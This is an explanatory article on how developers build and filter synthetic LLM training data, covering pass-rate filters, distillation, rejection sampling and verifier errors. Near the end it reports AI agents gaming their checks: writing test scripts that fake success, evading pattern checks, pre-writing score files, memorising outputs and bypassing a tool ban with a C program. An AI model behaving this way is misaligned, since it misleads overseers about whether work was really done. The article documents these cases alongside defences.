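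Some faults can still get through. No gate checks that the agent needed every step, so a task with a shortcut that works only occasionally would pass. If the article on the station names the wrong architect, the agent will probably find the same wrong name, and its success will seem to confirm the answer.

### Filtering by pass rate in other releases

Other developers use similar filters with different limits. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes testing search questions with the same eight attempts without tools. The developers then drop questions that an early agent solves within a few steps, and use another agent to check that the answer is correct and unique. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a stricter rule, which keeps a search question only if an agent confirms that the reference answer is right and that every answer from several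 differently configured agents is wrong. Neither rule requires any agent to reach the right answer, so both rely more on a model's judgement that the question is sound.

DeepSeek kept its other synthetic agent tasks, such as planning a trip under a budget, only if its model solved them at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. A hundred attempts per task take a lot of compute, but they identify nearly every task that a model solves one time in twenty.

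Two smaller projects also use an upper limit. *Vela* (2026) covers training tasks based on user behaviour, and *ProgAgent* (2026) covers agents that combine tools by writing programs.

| Source | Model that attempts the tasks | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, general agent tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | solved at least once in 100 attempts |
| *Vela* | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, without a reasoning trace | average score of 0.2 to 0.8 over four attempts |
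| *ProgAgent* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | solved one to six times in eight, at each of four task sizes |

Evidence that such filters improve the trained model is mixed. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 57.8% of its test problems after supervised fine-tuning with a filter that excluded always-solved and never-solved tasks, compared with 54.2% without the filter. Both versions trained only on correct attempts, which never-solved tasks don't have, so the gain must come from excluding the always-solved tasks.

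Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test the other end of the range, tasks that are never solved. Averaged over two benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points from training on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, 0.9 when sometimes-solved tasks replaced the never-solved ones, and 3.9 from training on 512 audited tasks that matched the original set in difficulty.

The training method explains why the filter did so little. It compares eight attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task when all eight get the same score. In the original set, 74% of the never-solved tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes, but these tasks almost never affected training. Only 20% of the sometimes-solved tasks had such tests, but those faulty tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which the model learned. A pass-rate filter keeps all of them. The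 size of the gain is uncertain because the experiment covers one model with three runs per set, and the runs' scores overlap on each benchmark. The explanation is better supported, because the researchers traced it through the training records.

### What the gates discard

Strict checks can remove most of what a pipeline produces. In the *K2-Horizon* runs for multi-document questions, only about a quarter of the conversations passed, with 47,653 verified and about 145,000 failing the necessity ablation or a later check. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training research agents, reports that its developers generated 17,000 tasks with checkable answers. They had 8,737 left after refining the scoring criteria and 5,934 after removing tasks with faulty scoring scripts.

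Writing tasks within a chosen range of difficulty is hard. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, asked five AI agents to write tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve in one to four of six attempts. Depending on the agent, only 14.6% to 25.0% of the tasks fell in that range. The agent with the highest share had twelve tasks in the range, but seven failed other checks, apparently mostly because they were too close to the task the agent had started from. Rewriting can save some of the effort. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes obscuring the details of a search question step by step until it separates strong agents from weak ones.

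These tests also shape which tasks remain, because "too easy" and "too hard" are relative to particular models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes search questions that were generated backwards from Wikipedia articles and filtered for difficulty. They were useful early in training but largely too easy by the end. Rules meant to ensure quality can favour either questions that models can already answer or questions they can't. The *Micius-Flash* developers kept only knowledge questions on which several strong models agreed with the reference answer, whereas DeepSeek kept only search questions that all its agents got wrong.

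Discarding tasks that no available model solves does little harm in supervised fine-tuning, since there is no correct attempt to copy. In reinforcement learning, it can remove tasks that the model would have learned to solve. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the model earned a reward during training on 7.6% of attempts at never-solved tasks that passed the audit, compared with 0.8% for the faulty ones. It is better to check why a task has a zero pass rate before deleting it. The *K2-Horizon* team does this for its science problems and keeps those that prove to be hard. For multi-document questions, it records whether a weak model succeeded instead of filtering on the result, and it keeps the rejected conversations in a separate, labelled set. Developers with a stronger model can then choose a different cut-off without regenerating the tasks.

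## Teacher models and how their answers become training data

Once a task has passed its tests, a teacher model usually has to answer it, and a student model then learns from the answer. Developers call this distillation. The word has two meanings, which differ in how much access to the teacher a developer needs.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

In its older meaning, distillation is training a student to match the teacher's token probabilities. Suppose an answer to the train question has reached "The journey takes 2 hours and". The teacher might give the token "15" a probability of 0.90 and "fifteen" 0.07, with the remaining 0.03 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. The student learns to match all of these probabilities, so a single example teaches it that "fifteen" is also acceptable and that nearly everything else is wrong.

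In its newer, looser sense, distillation means training a student on text that the teacher wrote. Each record then gives the student only one token at each position, "15" in most records and "fifteen" in a few, so the student needs many examples to learn how likely the teacher is to write each one. This is less efficient, but it requires only the text. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), for example, describes distilling reasoning from two teachers' public solutions, without using their weights, token probabilities or hidden reasoning.

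Most developers want the teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers. Lambert notes that providers of closed models stopped returning reasoning traces, which pushed developers towards open-weight teachers. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model and record its full output, including the reasoning.

### What fine-tuning on teacher text optimises

Mathematically, the two kinds of distillation are closer than they look. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives the complete response $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the student's probability of giving the same response. If the developer samples responses from the teacher, the average SFT loss is

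$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x)$ splits the right-hand side in two:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)}_{\text{teacher's entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)}$$

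The teacher's entropy doesn't depend on the student, so training can't change it. The rest of the SFT loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Reducing the loss therefore reduces this divergence, called the forward KL. With enough sampled text, training a student to copy the teacher's words leads toward the same result as training it to match the teacher's probabilities.

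The forward KL is large when the student gives little probability to answers the teacher often writes. Suppose the teacher solves half of its train problems by counting forward and half by converting the times to minutes, while the student counts forward 99% of the time. The forward KL is then about 1.6, and it would grow without limit as the student's use of the other method approached zero. SFT therefore pushes a student to cover everything its teacher does, even if the student is too small to do more than one method well.

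### The student has to continue its own answers

During SFT, the student predicts each token from a partial answer that the teacher wrote. When someone uses the model, it has to continue its own partial answer instead. If it wrongly writes that there are three full hours between 14:50 and 17:05, another mistake becomes more likely, because the teacher would rarely write such a sentence and the student has had little practice at recovering from one. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

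Longer responses are more likely to contain such a slip. If the chance is one in 10,000 per token, 55% of 8,000-token responses will contain at least one. Lambert draws an analogy with a result about agents that learn from demonstrations. If a student disagrees with its teacher on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in the teacher's demonstrations, its total error over $L$ steps can grow as fast as $\epsilon L^2$, because there are $L$ chances to slip and each slip can spoil up to $L$ later steps. If the teacher instead corrects the student at the steps the student itself reaches, the error grows only as $\epsilon L$.

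The analogy is loose, as Lambert acknowledges, because a language model's loss compares probabilities rather than counting wrong actions. The quadratic figure is also a worst case. Reasoning traces include the teacher's false starts and corrections, so a student trained on them probably gets some practice at recovering from mistakes, though only the kinds its teacher makes.

Developers can also create training data from a model's mistakes. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers used a preliminary fine-tuned model to find the decisions where unsuccessful attempts tended to go wrong. They generated similar cases and obtained a corrected action for each, given everything that had happened up to that point. They then trained the final model, starting from its pretrained checkpoint, on both these corrections and complete trajectories.

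### Who the teachers are

Using an outside model as the teacher takes the least preparation. For the final supervised fine-tuning of its models, the *K2-Horizon* team mainly used two open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash, to write tasks and attempt them. The team's largest model trained on all the attempts, right or wrong, for 280 billion tokens, and then on only the correct ones for another 50 billion. An outside teacher may be stronger than any model the developer has, but the trained model may also pick up unwanted habits from it, such as calling itself by another company's name.

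A developer with a family of models can use the larger ones to teach the smaller, as Alibaba did with Qwen3 in 2025. This method can't provide a teacher for the largest model. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a developer at that scale may find no stronger open-weight model to use as a teacher.

Several developers now train specialist models as teachers. A specialist can outperform a final model of the same size in its own field because all of its reinforcement learning went into that field. According to independent research notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine specialists, one for each combination of domain and reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialists for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* in parallel with the main model's reinforcement learning, and some of them had a separate SFT stage for agent tasks.

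### DeepSeek-V4's specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on two open-weight models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, describes how the developers combine specialist models into one. They fine-tune a model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, then train it by reinforcement learning with prompts and rewards from that domain. They also train separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, using different penalties on length. Finally, they use on-policy distillation to train one student model from more than ten specialists. This step replaces the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for its previous model.

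"On-policy" means that the student generates the training responses. A specialist computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token at every position in each response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. This corrects the student in the situations it actually reaches, which addresses the mismatch in SFT.

With $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ for specialist $i$ and $w_i$ for that specialist's weight, the loss is

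$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

The student now comes first in the divergence, which makes this the reverse KL. For one prompt $x$ and one specialist $E$, it expands to a sum over the positions $t$ of a response $a$ that the student wrote, and over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, a_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, a_{<t})}{\pi_E(v \mid x, a_{<t})}$$

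The reverse KL is large when the student gives substantial probability to something that the specialist would not write. It increases much less when the student leaves out something the specialist would write. The student that counts forward 99% of the time has a reverse KL of about 0.64, and this would rise only to 0.69 if it never converted to minutes. A student can therefore settle on one good method, which makes its answers less varied.

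In the formula as written, every specialist contributes to the loss on every prompt, but according to the report's explanation, the mathematics specialist guides mathematics and the coding specialist guides code. Lambert writes the loss with weights that depend on the prompt, which fits that explanation better. DeepSeek's software also sorts the training samples by teacher, which suggests that each sample has only one teacher.

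Summing over the vocabulary takes a lot of computing resources because it has more than 100,000 tokens. Earlier implementations used only the token that the student wrote, which gives the right value on average but is very noisy. For instance, suppose the student gives "15" a probability of 0.9 and "25" a probability of 0.1, while the specialist gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The exact divergence at this position is 0.14, but the one-token estimate is −0.10 when the student writes "15" and 2.30 when it writes "25".

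DeepSeek's developers report that this noise often made training unstable, so they compute the full sum. Storing every probability from every specialist would take far too much space, so they store the output of the specialist's last layer at each position and convert it to probabilities as needed during training. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists a less demanding option in public training software, which compares only the teacher's most likely tokens.

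On-policy distillation is popular, but it is unclear how much it improves on SFT. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) directly compares the two on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, where the model scored 65.7% after on-policy distillation and 65.4% after ordinary SFT, a difference too small to favour either method. Geometry answers may be too short for errors to build up much, and the theory predicts larger gains for long agent tasks.

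Developers can also combine specialists by merging their weights instead of using distillation. The *K2-Horizon* team merged its five specialists in a few minutes and kept most of their gains. On a web-browsing benchmark, the merged model scored 68.1, compared with the search specialist's 62.5. On a banking benchmark, it scored 19.5, below the tool-use specialist's 24.0 but above the 11.0 of the model they all started from. *DeepSeek-V4* presents distillation as a way to avoid the losses that often come with merging weights, but the two developers used different specialists and tests, so their results don't settle which method is better. The K2-Horizon team also used on-policy distillation with several teachers for its smallest model.

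### What written answers are still for

The stages before on-policy distillation need written answers, though on-policy distillation itself does not. Every DeepSeek specialist starts with SFT. A model that almost never succeeds learns little from reinforcement learning.

In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show how much this head start can matter. They trained a 35-billion-parameter student model to answer questions about long documents. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on CL-bench, a test of 1,899 such tasks, from 13.7% to 16.9%. SFT on 9,625 teacher answers, followed by reinforcement learning on the same prompts, raised it to 24.6%.

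On-policy distillation has a similar problem at the start, because the teacher's next-token probabilities are of little use if the student's response is nonsense. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a common arrangement. The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 20,000 solutions written by a teacher. The student then wrote four responses to each of 50,000 other prompts and learned from the teacher's probabilities on those responses.

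A team that wants to learn from another company's model usually has to train on the text that model writes rather than on its token probabilities. Lambert points out that comparing probabilities token by token requires the two models to share a tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If one model splits "17:05" into three tokens and the other into five, their predictions don't line up, but either model can still train on the other's written answers.

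Written data can also repair specific gaps late in training, as K2-Horizon's final SFT did for unfamiliar formats in the software that runs agents.

Faults in written data can still reach a model whose last training stage was on-policy distillation, because its teachers trained on that data. Outsiders can rarely inspect the data. DeepSeek (2026) states in the V4 model card that its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically", with a small portion possibly based on user input. This description does not identify the models that wrote the answers.

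### Whether data can be better than its teacher

Training data can be much better than the teacher's usual output if a verifier removes the teacher's failed attempts, a procedure called rejection sampling. *K2-Horizon* argues that recording a teacher's attempts yields data that is at best as good as the teacher, which is true on average if the developer keeps every attempt, but not if the failures are removed. A teacher that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time, and the student is then trained only on the successes. In the terms of the derivation above, the student moves towards the teacher's distribution restricted to accepted responses. Rejection sampling doesn't help with tasks the teacher never solves, and it depends on the verifier being right.

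A separate question is whether the student itself can beat its teacher. Wu and colleagues had three teachers answer the same questions, trained a copy of the student on each set of answers, and then trained two of the copies further with reinforcement learning. The table gives scores on CL-bench in per cent.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student after SFT | Student after SFT and reinforcement learning |
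|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | not reported |

After SFT alone, every student scored below its teacher. The two students that were then trained with reinforcement learning overtook their teachers. The lead over GLM-5.2 is fairly convincing, but the lead over Qwen3.8 is less than a point, which is within the sampling error for a test of this size. The extra ability came from new information in the scores of a judge model, which graded each attempt against criteria written for the question. The advantage did not carry over to a companion test about everyday situations, where the two students scored 9.1 and 13.8, while their teachers scored 12.3 and 17.3.

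The highest-scoring teacher produced the lowest-scoring student, though by only a tenth of a point. Guha and colleagues had also found, with reasoning data, that a stronger model is not necessarily a better teacher. A developer should therefore compare several candidate teachers by training small students on samples from each, since benchmark scores may lead to the wrong choice.

### Recording more than the teacher saw

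*K2-Horizon* tries to improve data quality in another way, by giving the teacher an easier problem than the one in the training record. The simplest case is questions about long documents. Models often miss facts in the middle of a long text, so the teacher sees only short sections of it. Software splits each document into sections of at most 512 tokens, scores them for quality and picks four good ones. The teacher writes a question about these sections and answers it from them alone. The pipeline then replaces the sections in the training record with the full document, which can be up to 512,000 tokens long.

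The teacher model reads only about 2,000 tokens of a document for each question, and the answer must stay the same when the rest of the document is added back. The team calls this rule answer invariance. For example, if one section of a 300-page engineering report explains that an inspector closed the east gate because of corrosion, the model can generate a question about why the inspector closed the gate, because the section gives the reason. It may not generate a question about how many gates the inspector closed, because other pages might mention more. The method produced 211 billion tokens of training data.

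The rule depends on a model judging what the unseen pages might contain. If page 240 of the report corrects the finding about corrosion, the recorded answer is wrong because it was written without that page. The reasoning trace also leaves out the search for the right passage. It shows only how to reason from that passage, so the student has to learn to find it without an example.

Without intervention, a teacher in a research conversation tends to answer after a handful of searches, and its work gets worse as the conversation grows. The team therefore keeps two versions of each conversation. The full record holds every message and search result. The teacher works from a shorter version with the instructions, the first request and the most recent messages, up to 100 messages and 100,000 tokens. After each burst of searches, it writes a short summary so that its findings are still available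 when the original results drop out of the shorter version.

Every conversation has a target length of 32,000, 128,000 or 512,000 tokens. Research continues until the conversation reaches 80% of its target or 100 turns, and the teacher then writes its final answer. A simulated user prolongs the conversation by asking for more detail, challenging a finding or changing direction. Until the conversation reaches 60% of its target, this user can't send messages that invite a conclusion. If the teacher stalls, software sends it an instruction to continue, which the pipeline later deletes.

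The median conversation reached 95%, 87% and 82% of the three targets, so the method controls length, but this doesn't show that the questions needed so much research. Because the instructions to continue are deleted from the record, the teacher appears to have chosen to keep searching, and a student could learn to keep searching after it already has a good answer.

For long coding sessions, the team chains pull requests from the same repository in their original order. Each pull request becomes a new user request, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempts in a fresh session, starting from the files the previous session left. A short handoff note lists what has been done, what still needs checking and which files matter. Afterwards, the pipeline removes the notes and joins the sessions into one conversation. The team built 10,175 chains, with a median length of 113 pull requests. Each run stops once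 it has used about 512,000 tokens, which was enough for 3 to 27 requests. The resulting conversations contain about 7 billion tokens in total.

The original project's solutions are public, so the team blocked the obvious ways of downloading them. An agent could still have downloaded them by writing its own program, but the team saw no sign of this in the records it inspected.

Chaining makes the sessions more realistic in one respect, because the agent has to work with the results of its earlier mistakes. But each task comes from a pull request that someone wrote against the real project, so if the agent failed to add a function in its second turn, the fifth may require extending a function that doesn't exist. The agent may also reopen a file in a fresh session because it has no memory of reading it, even though the file's contents appear earlier in the joined record. A student model trained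 on that record could learn to reread files unnecessarily.

### An advisor that holds the solution

Coding agents often fail by stopping too soon, or by continuing to edit after reaching a correct solution. *K2-Horizon* addresses this with an advisor, a second model that can read the reference solution and the hidden tests but can't edit the code. The advisor reviews the agent's work whenever the agent is about to submit, and in some runs also at regular intervals. It can accept the next step or send the agent back with a cue.

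Suppose the task is to make a booking system release the seat whenever it refunds a ticket. The solver corrects the refund, runs one test and prepares to submit, but the seat is still marked as sold. The advisor has access to a hidden test that covers the seat. Its cue must not mention the test or give the solution, and everything in the cue has to follow from material already available to the solver. The cue might read, "I've checked the refund amount, but I haven't looked at what happens to the seat." For models that allow it, the pipeline puts this sentence at the start of the solver's next stretch of reasoning, as if the solver had written it. The pipeline also prevents the solver from submitting on that turn, so the solver has to keep working.

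The finished records leave out the abandoned submission and the advisor's private analysis. Fixed rules and two judge models check the records for leaks of this material and for reasoning that doesn't make sense without it.

On-policy self-distillation, which Lambert describes, uses a similar idea without writing the hint into the data. The model acts as its own teacher by seeing a hint about a mistake in its attempt, then trains as the student, without the hint, towards the probabilities it produced as teacher. The software company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 this way. A student trained on K2-Horizon's records, by contrast, learns to write the doubts. That may be a useful habit, but the doubts come from an advisor that already knows something is wrong, and the student has to decide when to doubt without that knowledge.

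The team ran the solver on 168,990 tasks, and it solved 91,466 (54.1%). The team then reran the 77,524 failures with the advisor and got 31,954 more successes, which raised the share of tasks with at least one successful trajectory to 73.0%. This is useful for producing data because the extra tasks would otherwise have had no correct attempt to copy.

It doesn't measure how much the advisor helped, because only the failed tasks got another attempt and some would have succeeded without advice. If the solver had a one-in-five chance of solving each one, a plain rerun would have solved about 15,500, nearly half of the gain. The team notes that the figures are not pass rates under matched conditions. A matched comparison would rerun the same failures without the advisor, with the same number of attempts and similar compute.

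The gains also varied widely. On one collection of terminal tasks, the advised reruns solved about half of the failed tasks, raising the share solved from 30.5% to 66.9%. In science and mathematics, they solved roughly a fifth of the failed problems, raising the share from 87.4% to about 90%. The advisor may be better at catching unfinished work than faulty reasoning, but the remaining science problems may also be harder or have wrong reference answers.

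Wrong references and bad tests are a particular risk here because the advisor sees the hidden tests, and the same tests decide whether the final attempt counts. In the SWE-Gym audit described earlier, many tests rejected reasonable fixes. The K2-Horizon team tells its advisor to judge whether the code works rather than how closely it resembles the reference. But an advisor that has read a faulty test could still keep rejecting correct fixes until the solver writes one that passes the test, and the pipeline would record the result as a success.

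## Checking answers by running them or matching them

Software can check many answers without using a model to judge them. It can compare a numerical answer with a stored one, run a program against tests, or count the words in a paragraph. These checks take little enough compute to run on millions of answers. Developers use them mainly for rejection sampling.

### The rejection-sampling algorithm

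For each task, a pipeline does the following:

1. Draw $n$ responses from the teacher model, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Run the verifier on each response.
3. Discard the responses that the verifier rejects.
4. Store the accepted responses as training examples, often with a limit per task.
5. If the verifier accepts none, drop the task, draw more responses, or try a stronger teacher.

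As with the difficulty tests for search questions, if each attempt is correct with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A teacher model that is right half the time needs five attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, while one that is right 2% of the time needs 149.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average $p$ for a whole dataset greatly overestimates how many tasks will be solved. To build *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), an open dataset of coding-agent trajectories, Together AI had the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B make four or eight attempts at each of 51,201 tasks and ran the repository's tests on every result. On R2E-Gym, one of the three task collections, 62.9% of single attempts passed. If every task had that pass rate, eight attempts would solve 99.96% of them, but they solved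 only 80.3%. The model failed every attempt at about a fifth of the tasks and succeeded on roughly 78% of its attempts at the rest. Most of the extra attempts therefore produced more solutions to tasks the model could already solve.

Of the 258,134 trajectories, 155,144 passed. The published rates for the three collections imply that about a third of the tasks had no passing trajectory and so supplied no training examples. Failed attempts took 18% to 28% more steps on average than successful ones. Together AI presents filtering them out as an advantage, because a student model trained only on successes should learn to work efficiently. But long attempts may also come from hard tasks, in which case the filter removes some of the most demanding work along with the aimless work.

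### How much of the kept data is correct

Verifiers make mistakes. Suppose that a verifier accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong answers at rate $f$. Out of all attempts, a share $pt$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong and accepted. The correct share of the kept set is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The table applies this to a verifier with $t=0.95$ and $f=0.05$, and to 16 attempts per task.

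| Teacher's chance of a correct answer | Responses kept out of 16, on average | Correct share of the kept responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.8 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 28% |

The verifier gives 95% correct data on medium tasks but mostly wrong data on the hardest ones. The kept data is also skewed towards easy tasks, because a task in the top row supplies about 13 times as many records as one in the bottom row. Limiting the records per task reduces the skew but doesn't make the hard records more reliable. Drawing more responses doesn't make them more reliable either, because $n$ doesn't appear in the formula. Even if the teacher can't solve a task at all, this verifier will accept at least one of 16 wrong answers 56% of the time.

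On hard tasks, the share of accepted answers that are correct depends much more on $f$ than on $t$. Raising $t$ from 0.95 to 1 would lift that share in the bottom row only from 28% to 29%. Reaching 95% would require a verifier that accepts only about one in a thousand wrong answers. Wrongly rejecting an answer usually just means generating another, while a wrongly accepted answer goes into the training data.

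Real verifiers' error rates vary. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, where the same checks serve as rewards. In one, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Such a verifier worsens the skew towards easy tasks.

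While building Llama 3, Meta's developers kept only the coding responses that earned full marks from a judge model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. The developers recovered the loss by revising responses to the hardest prompts until the judge passed them.

### Matching a final answer

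To check a mathematical answer, software finds the final answer in the response, usually inside a box specified by the prompt. It then converts the answer to a standard form and compares it with the reference. One checker tested in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) makes the comparison in three stages. It accepts identical text, then numbers that differ by at most one part in 10,000, and finally expressions that SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, identifies as equivalent.

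Such checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, because a mistaken calculation seldom produces exactly the reference figure. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on 500 competition problems, and they cite a precision of at least 99% for such checkers on mathematics. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so it falls when the teacher is right less often. If half the answers in a test set are right and the checker accepts 90% of those, a precision of 99% means that it accepts about 0.9% of the wrong ones. The same checker's precision would be only about 67% on tasks that the teacher gets right 2% of the time.

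Wrong acceptances can be systematic. The three-stage checker's tolerance of one part in 10,000 is harmless for small whole numbers, but it lets through off-by-one errors whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. For example, the checker accepts 10,001 for a counting problem whose answer is 10,000.

Far more often, answer checkers reject correct answers because of how they are written. If the reference for the train question is "2 hours 15 minutes", a checker may reject "135 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) gives examples with even smaller differences. A checker can reject "f(x)=2x" because the reference has a space before the $x$, or reject an interval because it has $\infty$ where the reference has $+\infty$. In that project's audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

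Rule-based checkers reject correct answers more often outside mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that, of the answers OpenAI's GPT-4o judged correct, the checkers accepted 86% to 93% in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct. It did worst on lists and free text, and it could fail even on multiple-choice questions when the response gave the text of an option instead of its letter. Some of the gap may come from Gemini accepting wrong answers, since no person settled the disagreements.

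A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of checker. *Where the Verifier Fails* rewrote 4,990 reference answers in mathematically identical forms and tested four checker configurations on the rewrites. The most permissive configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%. Two configurations of the same library, math-verify, disagreed on about half. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that math-verify behaved differently from one version to the next, and that it can change a reference answer while reading it unless the developer first puts the answer in a box. To interpret a claim that answers passed math-verify, readers therefore need to know the version, the settings and how the reference answers were prepared.

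In supervised fine-tuning, wrongly rejecting correct answers changes the mix of problems in the data but adds no errors. A pipeline that relies on rules will probably keep too many problems whose answer is a single number and too few whose answers are lists, descriptions or quantities with units. Errors in the reference answers are more serious because they put wrong answers into the data.

### Running code against tests

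Software checks a program by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. For each test, the software gives the program an input, usually sets a time limit, and compares the output with the expected one. For an agent that edits a repository, the software applies the agent's changes and runs the project's tests.

Passing a test shows only that the program handles the tested inputs. Suppose a program computes the length of a train journey by subtracting the departure time from the arrival time. It passes any number of tests with daytime trains, but gives a negative duration for a train that leaves at 23:40 and arrives at 00:25.

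Weak test suites are common. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%. The original tests of another benchmark, MBPP, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but inspection showed that about half of those programs were correct, so $f$ in the formula is roughly 0.08. This average hides how errors cluster, because one missing test can let through every program that makes the same mistake.

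New tasks usually come without tests, so developers have models write them. Meta's pipeline for Llama 3 was an early large example and produced about a million coding dialogues:

1. The model wrote a programming problem inspired by a random snippet of real code, then a solution.
2. A parser and a linter, which analyse code without running it, looked for faults such as syntax errors and uninitialised variables.
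3. The model wrote unit tests, and software ran the solution against them.
4. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and revised its work. The pipeline kept only dialogues that passed every check.

Meta added this feedback because training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own unchecked output hadn't helped and could make it worse. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. However, the model could change either the code or the test after a failure, so some corrections may have weakened the test instead of fixing the program. The published 20% figure doesn't separate the two. The same model also wrote the problem, the solution and the tests, so all three could share a mistake. Meta claimed only to approximate correctness. It selected about 1.2 million of its 2.7 million synthetic coding examples by the model's own quality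 ratings.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a way to check generated tests against human solutions known to be correct or incorrect. DeepSeek's developers applied it to 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, contest sites that don't publish their test cases. A model wrote programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones meant to make slow solutions run out of time. The developers removed any test that correct submissions failed, which raises $t$, and then chose tests that incorrect submissions failed, which lowers $f$. Because it does both, this is the most convincing of the published methods, but it requires correct and incorrect human solutions, which newly invented problems don't have.

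For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI used QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, to write up to 16 responses to each coding prompt, and filtered them with test cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This produced about 467,000 records. Because the models were separate, the solver couldn't adjust a test to fit its code, but GPT-4.1's tests could still misrepresent the problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

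In early runs for *K2-Horizon*, the agents that built coding environments often wrote test scripts that reported success without properly testing the code. Some scripts only checked that the files from the reference solution existed, and others ran the tests but ignored the result. The team added pattern checks for such scripts, but agents got around them with custom commands, so a model now also reads each script and its execution record.

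The program under test can also tamper with its own grading. In the same team's science tasks, the solving agent originally had full administrator rights in the container where the verifier ran afterwards. It could write its score file in advance, or leave a process running that changed the score after grading. The team removed those rights and sealed the score directory. Verifiers that tried a fixed set of cases were also weak. An agent could pass one with a 25-entry table of memorised outputs, so the team added a probe that submits such a table and checks that it fails.

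### Rules for instructions and tool calls

A short function can check whether a response follows some instructions, such as to write exactly three paragraphs, use fewer than 200 words or include the phrase "subject to availability". The Allen Institute used such checks for two sets of instruction-following prompts in *Olmo 3*. QwQ-32B wrote the responses, and the team kept only those that passed. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on about 356,000 of the resulting examples.

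A rule produces the same result every time, but developers have to decide what it measures. A word counter can treat "well-known" as one word or two, so a response close to the required length may pass under one convention and fail under the other. A search for a required phrase may miss it because of a capital letter or a line break. Developers can find most of these faults by reading a few dozen rejected responses.

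A bigger concern is what a rule doesn't measure. A response can have three paragraphs, 180 words and the required phrase, and still be useless. Prohibitions are particularly easy to evade. *K2-Horizon* describes a task that banned a tool and checked for its name with a list of blocked words. An agent got past the list by writing a small C program that called the tool. *Checking the Checkers* includes a similar case in logic puzzles, where the checker tested only how the answer classified the examples. Models trained against it listed each example's classification instead of finding the general rule.

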